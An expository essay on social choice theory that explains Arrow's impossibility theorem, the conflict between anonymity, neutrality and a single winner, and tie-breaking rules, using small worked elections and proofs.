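# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the need for tie-breaking rules when preferences are combined

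## Choosing one option from many rankings

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one decision for the group. A town does this when it elects a mayor, a committee does it when it hires, and a company training a language model does it when its annotators disagree about which of two answers is better. Social choice theory is the study of procedures for aggregating preferences. Much of the work in the field, by economists, political scientists and computer scientists, consists of proofs about which requirements a procedure can meet together. The most famous is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

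People sometimes cite Arrow's theorem to support the claim that a system that has to return one choice must contain a tie-breaking rule. Whether that is right depends partly on the meaning of "tie", which can refer to at least three different things. A few definitions and some very small elections are enough to distinguish them.

### Profiles, rules and equal treatment

Voting theorists call the things voters choose among alternatives, or options. They can be candidates for mayor or, in an example from Zwicker's *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* (2016), different amounts to spend on a new firehouse.

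A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings on one decision. If Ann prefers a to b and Bob prefers b to a, the profile is Ann's ballot followed by Bob's. The histogram of a profile, a term Xia (2022) uses in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, records how many voters cast each ranking but not who they were. In this example, it is one ballot for a over b and one for b over a.

A voting rule takes a profile and returns one or more winning options. Plurality, for example, returns the option that the most voters rank first, or both options if two tie for the lead. A social ranking orders all the options for the group and may include ties, as in "a first, b and c tied for second". *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, calls a function that picks a winner a social choice function and one that ranks all the options a social welfare function.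 Arrow's theorem is about social welfare functions.

Anonymity means that exchanging the voters' names does not change the result. Plurality is anonymous because it depends only on how many votes each option gets. A committee rule that gives the president two votes is not anonymous. Neutrality means that relabelling the options relabels the result in the same way. If a wins, and every voter then swaps a and b on the ballot, b must win. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes to adopt a motion is not neutral, because adopting the motion takes more votes than rejecting it.

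Let r(P) be the result of applying rule r to a profile P, and let σ be a relabelling of the options. The rule is anonymous if r(P) = r(P′) whenever P and P′ have the same histogram. It is neutral if r(σ(P)) = σ(r(P)) for every profile and every relabelling, which means that relabelling the ballots before the count gives the same outcome as relabelling the result afterwards.

The last property is resoluteness, which means that the rule always returns exactly one result. Majority voting between two options is resolute when an odd number of people vote, but not when an even number do. The result can include more than one person. Xia (2024) notes in *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* that when the task is to choose a committee of two, a pair counts as one decision.

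Theorists tend to treat anonymity and neutrality as minimum requirements for a fair procedure, though in some settings they are unwanted. Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, mention committees that give their president more influence than the other members, and hiring committees that give female candidates an advantage. They also point out that many classical procedures are resolute, meaning that they always return a single outcome, only when there are two options and an odd number of voters. A committee that adopts one of these procedures and needs a single outcome therefore also has to agree on how to break ties.

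### Nine voters and three options

Suppose nine people rank three options as follows.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | a | b |

In pairwise comparisons, a beats b by 6 to 3, because the group of four and the group of two both prefer a to b. Similarly, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. Each of the nine voters has a consistent ranking, but adding the rankings up pair by pair produces a majority cycle, in which every option loses to some other option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this phenomenon in 1785.

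Other rules pick a single winner from these ballots. Under plurality, a wins with four first places, against three for b and two for c. Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the next choice listed, and repeats until some option has a majority. Here c is removed first, its two ballots go to a, and a beats b by 6 to 3.

The Borda count gives a different answer. With three options, each voter awards two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third:

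- a gets 4×2 + 3×0 + 2×1 = 10
- b gets 4×1 + 3×2 + 2×0 = 10
- c gets 4×0 + 3×1 + 2×2 = 7

So a and b tie, although twice as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. An equivalent definition, which *Aggregation* also gives, helps explain this result. It defines an option's Borda score as the number of votes the option receives across all its head-to-head contests. Option a receives six votes against b and four against c, while b receives three against a and seven against c. Both total ten because b's three extra votes against c offset its three-vote deficit against a.

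Options a and b tie in the Borda scores (10, 10, 7), but they differ on the ballots. Option a has more first places than b and wins their direct contest, while b has fewer last places (two against three). These differences cancel when the Borda count combines them into one number.

### When the ballots themselves are silent

Suppose one voter ranks the options a, b, c, another b, c, a, and a third c, a, b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses this profile to introduce the paradox of voting. A majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by 2 to 1. Plurality gives every option one vote, and Borda, with two points for first place and one for second, gives every option three points, so both rules produce a three-way tie.

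This deadlock is more fundamental than the Borda tie among the nine voters, because the ballot counts give no reason to prefer any one option. If we replace a with b, b with c and c with a on every ballot, the ballot a, b, c becomes b, c, a; the ballot b, c, a becomes c, a, b; and the ballot c, a, b becomes a, b, c. There is still one ballot of each kind, so any argument for a based on the counts is equally an argument for b and for c.

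The same rotation changes how many of the nine voters cast each ranking. It would turn four ballots reading a, b, c into four reading b, c, a, where there had been three. Every other relabelling also changes these counts, except the one that leaves every name alone. The nine-voter ballots therefore still hold information that a rule could use to choose an option, unlike the three-voter ballots.

### Three things that go by the name of tie

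A score tie occurs when two or more options get the same total under some rule. Whether options tie depends on the rule as well as the ballots. For example, the nine voters' ballots give a and b the same total under Borda but not under plurality.

A symmetric tie depends only on the ballots, not on the voting rule. It exists when some options can trade labels without changing the number of ballots for each ranking, so the ballots don't distinguish those options. No rule that treats all voters and all options equally can choose among them, so equal treatment can conflict with the requirement to choose a single winner.

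In a majority cycle, every contest between two options has a clear winner, so the cycle is not strictly a tie. But no option in the cycle wins all of its contests.

A cycle can occur with or without a symmetric tie, and so can its absence, as four small profiles show.

| Profile | Majority cycle? | Symmetric tie? | Borda result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine voters: 4 abc, 3 bca, 2 cab | Yes | No | a and b tie |
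| Three voters: 1 abc, 1 bca, 1 cab | Yes | Yes | a, b and c tie |
| Two voters: 1 ab, 1 ba | No | Yes | a and b tie |
| Three voters: 2 abc, 1 bca | No | No | a and b tie |

In the last row, two of the three voters rank a first, a beats both other options head to head, and no symmetry links a to b, yet Borda gives a and b four points each. This tie comes entirely from the scoring method. In the profile with two voters, by contrast, there is no cycle, but nothing in the rankings favors one option over another. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) likewise treats cycles and the conflict between equal treatment and a single winner as separate problems, with a theorem for each.

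A symmetric tie may involve only some of the options, and it does not always prevent a rule from finding a single winner. Xia constructs a profile of ten voters and five options in which swapping options 1 and 2 leaves the number of voters with each ranking unchanged. The veto rule, which elects whichever options the fewest voters rank last, returns both 1 and 2, and no method that treats all voters and all options equally can choose between them. Plurality on the same ballots returns option 3 alone, with four first places against two each for options 1, 2 and 4, so the symmetry between 1 and 2 does not affect the result.

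Some rules also turn cycles into score ties. The Copeland rule scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. In the nine-voter profile, every option has one win and one loss, so all three tie at zero. This tie is harder to break than Borda's. Suppose a thousand identical voters replace each of the nine, and one of them changes a ballot from b, c, a to b, a, c. This breaks the Borda tie, because a now has 10,001 points to b's 10,000. The Copeland tie remains, because c still beats a by nearly a thousand votes. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015) explain in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice* that under Borda, plurality and instant runoff, almost any small change to the ballots removes a tie, whereas rules like Copeland, which depend only on which option wins each head-to-head contest, can stay tied across a range of profiles.

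Score ties can also occur in the middle of a count. In an instant-runoff example from Freeman and colleagues, three voters rank c, b, a, two rank a, b, c, and two rank b, a, c. Options a and b tie for last place with two first choices each, and the winner depends on how the tie is handled. Removing a lets b beat c by 4 to 3, removing b lets a beat c by the same margin, and removing both, as some counters would, elects c. Freeman and colleagues reasonably object to removing both, because even if the electorate were a thousand times larger, one voter switching first choice would make c lose by a wide margin instead of winning.

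### Ways of breaking a tie

A tie-breaking rule picks one option from those the main rule leaves tied. Xia defines it formally as a function that takes the profile and the set of tied options and returns one option from that set. The common rules are simple, and the right-hand column applies each of them to the nine voters' Borda tie between a and b.

| Tie-breaking rule | How it picks | Result for a and b |
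|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of options | Take the tied option that stands highest on a list drawn up beforehand | a, if the list is alphabetical |
| Fixed voter or chair | Take the tied option that one designated person ranks highest | b, if the chair's ballot reads b, c, a |
| Status quo | Keep the option already in force, if it is among those tied | b, if b is current policy |
| Random option | Draw one of the tied options, each with the same chance | a or b, with probability 1/2 each |
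| Random ballot | Draw one voter's ballot and take the tied option it places highest | a with probability 2/3, b with probability 1/3 |

The same ballots can produce different winners, depending on which row a group has adopted. The two random methods differ because six of the nine ballots place a above b. Unlike a coin toss, a randomly drawn ballot reflects some of the information lost in the Borda totals.

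The methods also differ in whom they favour. A fixed order violates neutrality, the equal treatment of options, because an option can win the election because of its name. Deferring to the status quo also violates neutrality, while letting a fixed voter decide violates anonymity, the equal treatment of voters. Freeman and colleagues regard both kinds of equal treatment as basic to fairness in tie-breaking, so they set the fixed methods aside. That position is defensible for a theorist, but it would rule out the US Vice President's casting vote.

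Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind observe in *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking* that most earlier work on how hard it is to manipulate an election assumed ties were broken by a fixed order of candidates, often without saying so. The choice of tie-breaking rule can affect that difficulty. In *Ties Matter*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues compared breaking ties by a random ballot with breaking them by a random option, and found no general connection between how hard it is to compute a manipulating vote under one rule and under the other.

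In a trivial sense, every system that returns one choice contains a tie-breaking rule. Xia remarks that one can describe any voting rule as a tie-breaking rule added to a main rule that always declares every option a winner. Even plurality breaks ties on that description, so the claim is uninformative about any particular system. It has content only if the main rule uses the ballots, meets some reasonable requirements, and still selects more than one option on some profiles. The remaining questions are which requirements make such ties unavoidable, and whether Arrow's theorem, whose social rankings may themselves contain ties, is the reason.

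## What Arrow's theorem proves and what it says about ties

Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied how particular voting procedures behaved. Arrow instead wrote down a few conditions that a procedure for combining rankings might have to meet, and asked which procedures meet them all. He proved that no procedure does when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters. His theorem allows ties in the group's ranking but still holds if the definitions forbid them, which is a first reason to doubt that it has much to do with tie-breaking.

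### The five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Arrow's conditions on social welfare functions in the form that has since become standard.

1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure returns a result for every possible profile. Voters may rank options as equal, so there are 13 possible rankings of three options, and three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties. It has to be transitive, meaning that if a is at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c. A cycle therefore does not count as a result.
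3. Pareto condition: if every voter strictly prefers a to b, the group ranks a strictly above b.
4. Independence: the group's ranking of a against b depends only on how each voter ranks a against b.
5. No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to grasp. In the Borda tie between a and b among nine thousand voters, one voter changed a ballot from b, c, a to b, a, c, and a won. That voter still preferred b to a, and nobody else changed anything. The Borda count therefore fails independence, because the group's ranking of a against b changed while every voter's ranking of a against b stayed the same. Pairwise majority voting meets independence, the Pareto condition and the ban on dictators, but it fails social ordering when there is a majority cycle.

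Arrow's theorem is that, with three or more options and finitely many voters, every procedure fails at least one of the five.

### A proof by way of a pivotal voter

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) assumes the first four conditions and shows that some voter must then be a dictator. Below, a > b means the group ranks a strictly above b, and a ≥ b means it ranks a above b or ties them.

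He begins with the lemma that if every voter ranks an option b either strictly first or strictly last, then the group must also rank b strictly first or strictly last, even if half the voters put it first and half put it last. If the group did not, there would be two other options, a and c, with a ≥ b and b ≥ c in the group's ranking. Suppose every voter now moves c above a without moving b. Since b is at one end of every ballot, this changes no voter's ranking of b against a or c. By independence, the group's rankings a ≥ b and b ≥ c still hold, so a ≥ c by transitivity. But every voter now prefers c to a, so the Pareto condition gives c > a, a contradiction.

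The next step is to find a pivotal voter. In the starting profile, every voter ranks b last, so by the Pareto condition the group does too. The voters then move b from last place to first, one at a time. Once they have all done so, the group must rank b first. Some voter, n*, must therefore be the first whose move takes b off the bottom of the social ranking, and by the lemma b must jump straight to the top. Profile I is the list of ballots just before n* moves b, and profile II is the list just after.

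| Profile | Voters before n* | Voter n* | Voters after n* | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | b first | b last | b last | b last |
| II | b first | b first | b last | b first |
| III | b first | a above b above c | b last | a > b > c |

Profile III shows that n* decides between any two options other than b. Call them a and c, and suppose n* prefers a to c. To get from profile II to profile III, n* moves a above b, and everyone else rearranges a and c however they like while leaving b where it was. Each voter's ranking of a against b is now the same as in profile I, where the group put b last, so the group ranks a > b. Each voter's ranking of b against c is the same as in profile II, where the group put b first, so the group ranks b > c. By transitivity, the group ranks a > c. The other voters' rankings of a against c were arbitrary, so by independence the group prefers a to c whenever n*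 does.

That leaves pairs that include b, such as a and b. The same argument with c in the role of b shows that some voter decides every pair that does not include c, and so decides between a and b. This voter must be n*, because the group's ranking of a against b reversed between profiles I and II, and only n* changed a ballot. So n* is a dictator over every pair.

The lemma needs two options besides b, so the theorem applies only when there are at least three options. The search for n* needs a finite list of voters. With infinitely many voters, there may be no individual dictator, a result that Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, credits to Kirman and Sondermann.

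### Ties without the theorem, and the theorem without ties

In Geanakoplos's proof, ties appear only as a case of "≥". The lemma already covers that case, so a group cannot escape the theorem by declaring close calls to be ties. Forbidding ties does not help either, because Bonifacio proves the theorem for voters' and group rankings that are all strict. He calls a profile dictatorial if the group's ranking matches some voter's and no voter with a different ranking can change the group's ranking alone. He first shows that a procedure has a dictator exactly when all its profiles are dictatorial. He then shows that, given independence, any profile that is not dictatorial can be turned into one where the group ranks some x above some y although every voter prefers y to x. Since this proof involves no ties, it can hardly show that someone must break them.

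Ties also occur where Arrow's theorem does not apply. With two options, majority rule ranks a above b if more voters prefer a, b above a if more prefer b, and ties them if the numbers are equal. It meets all of Arrow's conditions. Any ranking of two options is transitive, independence holds trivially because there is no third option, the group ranks an option first if every voter prefers it, and no single voter always determines the result. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is also the only procedure for two options that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if the group is tied and one voter shifts towards a, the group then ranks a above b.

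When Ann prefers a and Bob prefers b, majority rule gives a tie and satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. If they can have only one of the two options, they need a tie-breaking rule, but this need has nothing to do with Arrow's theorem.

When there are three or more options, a procedure that ignores the ballots and always declares every option tied satisfies four of Arrow's five conditions. It is a special case of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls an imposed procedure, which returns the same ranking for every profile. It works for any ballots, produces a transitive ranking, satisfies independence trivially, and has no dictator, but it fails the Pareto condition.

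Unlike Arrow's theorem, the related Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s requires a rule to name exactly one winner. If at least three options can win under such a rule, and the rule accepts all profiles and has no dictator, then at some profile a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. According to the same encyclopedia entry, plurality and Borda become rules of this kind when supplemented with a tie-breaking criterion. But the theorem assumes a single winner, and neither it nor Arrow's theorem proves that tie-breaking rules are needed.

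### What equal treatment adds

The derivation below uses three voters to illustrate the connection between Arrow's conditions and ties. It assumes more than Arrow did, because it replaces the ban on dictators with anonymity (equal treatment of voters) and neutrality (equal treatment of options).

In the three-voter cycle, the ballots are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. As before, replacing a with b, b with c and c with a leaves the ballot counts unchanged, so by anonymity the social ranking must stay the same. If the group ranked a above b, neutrality would therefore require it to rank b above c as well, and repeating the relabelling would put c above a. Social ordering forbids this cycle. Ranking b above a would produce the reverse cycle, so the group must tie all three options.

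In this profile two voters prefer a to b, one prefers b to a, and the group ranks them as tied. Independence then requires a tie between a and b in every profile where the same two voters prefer a to b and the third prefers b to a. Anonymity extends this result to any two voters, and neutrality extends it to any two options, so every 2–1 split is a tie.

Now suppose the ballots read a, b, c; c, a, b; and c, a, b.

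- On a against c the voters split 1–2, so the group ties a and c.
- On c against b they split 2–1, so the group ties c and b.
- All three voters prefer a to b, so by the Pareto condition the group ranks a above b.

If a ties with c and c ties with b, transitivity requires a to tie with b. The conditions are inconsistent.

In this derivation, equal treatment forces ties, and Arrow's conditions then rule them out. Arrow's conditions do so for any number of voters. Geanakoplos proves a lemma that if no voter ties two options, the group cannot tie them either. Suppose the group ties a and b although no voter does. Put c just below b on every ballot. Everyone prefers b to c, so b > c, and since the group ties a with b, a > c. The voters divide over a and c exactly as they did over a and b. Next take a profile in which they still divide that way over a and c, and put b just below c on every ballot.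 Then a > c by independence and c > b by unanimity, so a > b. But each voter ranks a against b as before, when the group tied them, so this violates independence.

A procedure that meets Arrow's first four conditions therefore never returns a tie when no ballot contains one, which is nearly the opposite of the popular claim.

The remaining task is to give every 2–1 split a strict winner. In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) goes through all the ways to do this for three voters. He first shows that, given the Pareto condition and independence, the group must treat every pair of options in the same way. A rule then only has to specify, for each voter, whether that voter prevails when alone against the other two. These three yes-or-no choices give eight possible rules.

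| Voters who prevail when alone | Resulting rules | Ballots that produce a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Majority rule | abc, bca, cab |
| One | Three dictatorships, one for each voter | None exist |
| Two | Three rules that contradict one fixed voter unless all three agree | cba, bca, cab, if voter 1 is the one contradicted |
| All three | Minority rule | abc, bca, cab |

In the third row, voter 3 alone prefers a to b and prevails, voter 2 alone prefers b to c and prevails, and everyone prefers c to a, so the group has a cycle. D'Antoni then shows how to find, for any larger number of voters, a profile on which a given non-dictatorial rule breaks down. His proof makes Arrow's theorem a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. Majority rule cycles on some profiles, and so does every other non-dictatorial rule that decides pair by pair and respects unanimity.

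### If ties need not be transitive

The three-voter derivation ended in a contradiction because a tied with c and c tied with b, yet a ranked above b. One might accept that result and require only quasi-transitivity, which means that strict preferences are transitive but ties need not be. Arrow had defended full transitivity because it makes a collective choice independent of the path taken to it. Charles Plott made that idea precise in 1973. If a group divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the options that survive, its final choice should not depend on the initial division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that quasi-transitivity is enough to guarantee this, which is some reason to settle for it.

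Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a procedure can meet all of Arrow's other conditions if ties may be intransitive. His example, the Pareto extension rule, ranks one option above another if every voter strictly prefers it, and otherwise ties the two. For the ballots a, b, c; c, a, b; and c, a, b, the rule ranks a above b and ties each of them with c, as in the derivation.

Sen noted that few people would find the Pareto extension rule attractive. One dissenter is enough to produce a tie. Suppose 99 voters rank the options b, a, c and one voter ranks them a, b, c. The rule ties a and b, and if the group breaks ties alphabetically, a wins even though 99 of the 100 voters prefer b. The rule also ties every pair of options on the nine voters' ballots.

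A rule that declares a tie whenever voters disagree leaves most choices to the tie-breaking rule. If each of n voters is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, they all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1/4 for three voters, 1/256 for nine and about one in 524,000 for twenty. Real voters agree more often than this, but in any sizeable electorate someone will usually dissent.

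Allan Gibbard showed that any procedure that also allows intransitive ties but decides more is an oligarchy. He originally wrote the paper for a graduate seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Sen taught in 1968–69, according to Weymark (2014), in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*. In an oligarchy, a fixed set of voters, the oligarchs, has two powers. If they all strictly prefer x to y, the group ranks x above y. If any one of them strictly prefers x to y, the group cannot rank y above x. Any issue that divides the oligarchs therefore ends in social indifference, as Gibbard (2014) explains in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*. He regards his finding as no less embarrassing than Arrow's original result.

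Dictatorship is an oligarchy of one, and the Pareto extension rule makes everybody an oligarch. Between these extremes, a group can reduce the number of ties only by giving fewer people a veto. Under the coin-toss assumption, two oligarchs with strict preferences leave half of all pairs tied, three leave three quarters, and nine leave 255 out of 256. A group that insists on anonymity must make every voter an oligarch, because it cannot single out some of them.

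Breaking these ties one pair at a time can create a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that majority voting can produce intransitive ties without any majority cycle, using one voter who ranks the options c, a, b and another who ranks them b, c, a. Both voters prefer c to a, but they split over a against b and over b against c. If the group settles each tied pair in alphabetical order, it ranks a above b and b above c, which creates a cycle because c is still above a. A rule that considers all the tied options together and picks one avoids this, but whether a or b wins may then depend on where voters place c, which violates independence.

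### When the dictator is indifferent

Under Arrow's definition of a dictator, whenever the dictator strictly prefers a to b, so does the group. If the dictator ranks a and b as equal, the theorem does not determine how the group ranks them.

When the dictator is indifferent between two options, the group can rank them in several ways. It can tie them, as the dictator does, or it can turn to a second voter, then to a third if the second is also indifferent, and so on down a list. Such a procedure still meets the first four of Arrow's conditions. The other voters on the list break the dictator's ties, which is the reverse of a casting vote, where the chair breaks a tie among the other members.

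Majority voting among the other voters cannot always break the dictator's ties. Suppose the dictator is indifferent among a, b and c, and three other voters rank them a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Majority voting among those three produces a cycle, which a social ordering cannot contain. Arrow's theorem applies again to the remaining voters. If the group respects their unanimous preferences whenever the dictator is indifferent, one of them must be a dictator in those cases.

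The word "dictator" can also mislead about who has power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no views of his own and adopts those of whoever sits next to him. Whenever Zelig has a strict preference, his neighbour shares it and the two form a majority, so Zelig meets the definition of a dictator even though he only copies someone else. This is possible only because some profiles never arise. If the procedure has to cover every profile, a dictator's strict preference prevails even when everyone else disagrees.

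### Picking one winner from a cycle

Plurality elected *a* from the nine voters' ballots without a tie. Suppose every voter then moves *b* to last place and changes nothing else.

| Number of voters | Original ballot | Ballot with b moved last |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| 3 | b, c, a | c, a, b |
| 2 | c, a, b | c, a, b |

Plurality now elects c by 5 votes to 4. The winner has changed from a to c even though no voter has changed how they rank a relative to c. Instant runoff also switches from a to c. Under Borda, c moves from last place to first, with 14 points to 13 for a and 0 for b.

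Something similar happens with the three-voter cycle, which does need a tie-breaking rule. Whichever option the rule picks, two of the three voters prefer some other option. If it picks a, they prefer c. If everyone then moves b to last place, c has two of the three first places, so any rule that follows the majority in such a plain case will elect c. Similarly, if the tie-breaking rule had picked b, moving c to last place would elect a, and if it had picked c, moving a to last place would elect b. The failure occurs under every tie-breaking rule, though the pair of options that shows it depends on which option the rule picks.

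Iain McLean thinks voting methods should satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, because methods that violate it are badly exposed to strategic voting. Gerry Mackie objects that the condition excludes information that is relevant in any ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, the group's ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush could not depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Mackie seems right that "irrelevant" is a poor name for an option that voters can choose.

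Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the difficulty to combining independence with a requirement he calls fixity, that a single social preference relation should govern the group's choices whichever options are available. He argues that Arrow's case for independence, that preferences about unavailable options should not count, undermines any reason to want fixity. If he is right, a group need not be making a mistake when it chooses a from a, b and c, but chooses c once b has withdrawn.

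Any procedure that accepts every profile, ranks three or more options transitively, respects unanimity and has no dictator must violate independence for some profiles. The theorem doesn't show how often such profiles occur. A tie-breaking rule can pick a winner from a cycle, but it cannot restore independence.

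## Why equal treatment and a single winner conflict

With two voters and two options, no rule can treat the voters alike (anonymity), treat the options alike (neutrality) and always return exactly one winner (resoluteness). This is why Ann and Bob, who disagree about two options, need a tie-breaking rule. The result is separate from Arrow's theorem and much simpler. Xia calls it the ANR impossibility, after anonymity, neutrality and resolvability (his word for resoluteness), and remarks that its proof is so short that people often regard the result as folklore.

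Larger groups sometimes escape the conflict and sometimes don't, depending on how many voters and options there are.

### The proof for two voters

Let P be the profile in which Ann ranks a above b and Bob ranks b above a, and let σ be the relabelling that swaps a and b. Suppose some rule r has all three properties. Because r is resolute, it returns either a or b at P. Suppose it returns a (the argument for b is the same).

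1. By neutrality, relabelling the ballots relabels the result, so r(σ(P)) = σ(r(P)) = b.
2. In σ(P), Ann ranks b above a and Bob ranks a above b. There is still one ballot of each kind, so by anonymity r(σ(P)) = r(P) = a.

The rule would have to return both a and b at σ(P), which contradicts resoluteness.

Unlike the proof of Arrow's theorem, this proof does not use independence, the Pareto condition or a social ranking. Giving up any one of the three properties avoids the contradiction. Majority rule, for example, does not always choose a single winner because it allows ties.

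### Which numbers of voters and options conflict

Hervé Moulin showed that when voters submit strict rankings, the three properties conflict if and only if the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters. Each divisor must be greater than 1 and may appear more than once.

| Voters | Divisors greater than 1 | Options | Options as a sum of those divisors | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
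| 3 | 3 | 2 | None | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | None | No |
| 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 5 | 2 + 3 | Yes |
| 9 | 3, 9 | 4 | None | No |

Ordinary majority voting has all three properties when three voters choose between two options. When they choose among three options, no rule can have all three properties, as the three-voter cycle shows.

The case of six voters and five options shows why sums matter. Since 5 = 2 + 3, we can split the options into a pair, a and b, and a trio, c, d and e. Take the relabelling that swaps a and b and at the same time replaces c with d, d with e, and e with c. Applying it repeatedly to the ballot a, b, c, d, e produces six different ballots before the first one comes round again:

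- a, b, c, d, e
- b, a, d, e, c
- a, b, e, c, d
- b, a, c, d, e
- a, b, d, e, c
- b, a, e, c, d

Suppose each of the six voters casts one of these ballots. The relabelling turns each ballot into the next, so the counts stay the same, but it replaces every option with a different one. If an anonymous and neutral rule elects an option, it must therefore also elect the option that replaces it, so no option can win alone.

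The conflict arises only for such sums, for the following reason. Any profile of strict rankings has some number g of relabellings that preserve its ballot counts, including the one that changes nothing. Every relabelling except that one alters every strict ranking, so the g relabellings turn each ballot into g different ballots, all equally common, and g must divide the number of voters. The options can be grouped so that two are together whenever one of these relabellings turns one into the other. By the orbit-stabilizer theorem, which Xia also uses, the size of each group divides g and therefore the number of voters. If the relabellings leave no option in place, every group has more than one member, and the number of options is a sum of the kind Moulin describes. If the number of options is not such a sum, every profile has at least one option that stays in place, and a rule can elect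 such an option without treating anyone unequally.

Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, cite a result by Campbell and Kelly on how rarely the conflict is avoided. If two or more different primes divide the number of voters, only finitely many numbers of options avoid it. With 15 voters, the conflict arises whenever the number of options is a sum of 3s, 5s and 15s. This includes every number from 8 upwards, and only 2, 4 and 7 options avoid the conflict. With six voters, it arises for any number of options from 2 upwards.

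### A winner whom everyone ranks last

According to the table, nine voters can choose among four options with a rule that is anonymous, neutral and resolute. But suppose they vote as follows.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c | d |
| 3 | b | c | a | d |
| 3 | c | a | b | d |

Rotating a, b and c leaves the counts unchanged, so the rule cannot elect any of those three. Only d stays in place, so every rule with the three properties has to elect it, although all nine voters rank it last.

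A Pareto condition for winners excludes this result. It forbids electing an option if every voter prefers the same other option to it. Moulin showed that a rule can meet this condition and the other three only if no prime number up to the number of options divides the number of voters. For n voters and m options, this means that n and m! = 1 × 2 × … × m have no common divisor greater than 1, or gcd(n, m!) = 1. Nine voters and four options fail the test, because 3 divides 9 and is less than 4. In the earlier table, only three voters with two options and five voters with three options pass it.

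Ozkes and Sanver also work out how large the unavoidable ties are. If d divides the number of voters and is no larger than the number of options, every anonymous and neutral rule that meets the Pareto condition has some profile on which exactly d options tie. They prove this with ballots like those above, in which d options rotate through the top places and everyone ranks the remaining options below them in the same order. With twelve voters and four options, ties of two, three and four are all unavoidable.

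To pass this test with five options, a group must have a number of voters that is not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5, which leaves only 8 sizes out of every 30. A committee of seven passes, but it fails if one member is absent.

### Why familiar rules tie anyway

With five voters and three options, equal treatment and a single winner do not conflict, even if the rule must also satisfy the Pareto condition. Familiar rules can still produce a tie, as the following ballots show.

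| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 1 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | a | b |
| 1 | c | b | a |

Under Borda, all three options get five points. They also tie under Copeland, because a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 3 to 2. Under plurality, a and c tie with two first places each. But the ballots themselves do not force a tie, because only one ranking, a, b, c, appears twice. Any relabelling of the options that preserved the counts would have to preserve that ranking, and so would change no names.

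Moulin's conditions tell us whether some suitable rule exists, but a group may use a different rule. Many classical procedures guarantee a single winner only when there are two options and an odd number of voters. Bubboloni and Gori proved this for Borda, Copeland, minimax and Kemeny's rule in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2016). Minimax elects the option whose worst result in a pairwise contest is best. Kemeny's rule finds the ranking that matches the voters' preferences on as many pairwise comparisons as possible and elects the option at its top.

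Iterative plurality, which Ozkes and Sanver use in their proofs, returns a single winner for five voters and three options. It keeps the plurality winners, deletes all other options from the ballots and counts again, until a count eliminates no option. On the ballots above, the first count keeps a and c. With b deleted, c wins by three first places to two. When the procedure stops, the remaining options all have the same number of first places, so the number of remaining options must divide the number of voters. Neither 2 nor 3 divides 5, so only one option can remain.

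A group that prefers Borda can keep it. Bubboloni and Gori show that whenever gcd(n, m!) = 1, any anonymous and neutral rule has a tie-breaking rule that preserves both properties. The committee of five could use Borda and then apply iterative plurality to the options that tie. This would treat everyone equally, but the committee would still have to adopt the tie-breaking rule before counting.

### Which ties a fair rule can settle

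Moulin's conditions cover all the profiles of a given size at once, while Xia considers each profile separately. He calls a profile problematic for a main rule if every way of choosing one of that rule's winners violates anonymity or neutrality at that profile. If the main rule is anonymous and neutral, a profile is problematic exactly when, for each winning option, some relabelling of the options changes that option's label without changing the ballot counts.

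A fair tie-breaking rule can sometimes settle a tie even when the ballots are symmetric. Suppose Ann ranks the options a, b, c and Bob ranks them c, b, a. Swapping a and c on both ballots produces the same two rankings. Borda ties all three options at two points each, and a tie-breaking rule can elect b without favouring anyone, since the swap leaves b in place. Under plurality, only a and c tie, and no fair tie-breaking rule can choose between them.

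Ozkes and Sanver use the same pair of ballots to show how iterative plurality can narrow a Borda tie from three options to two. This helps if the aim is to leave fewer options, but makes matters worse if the aim is a single winner, because it eliminates the only option that equal treatment allows the group to choose.

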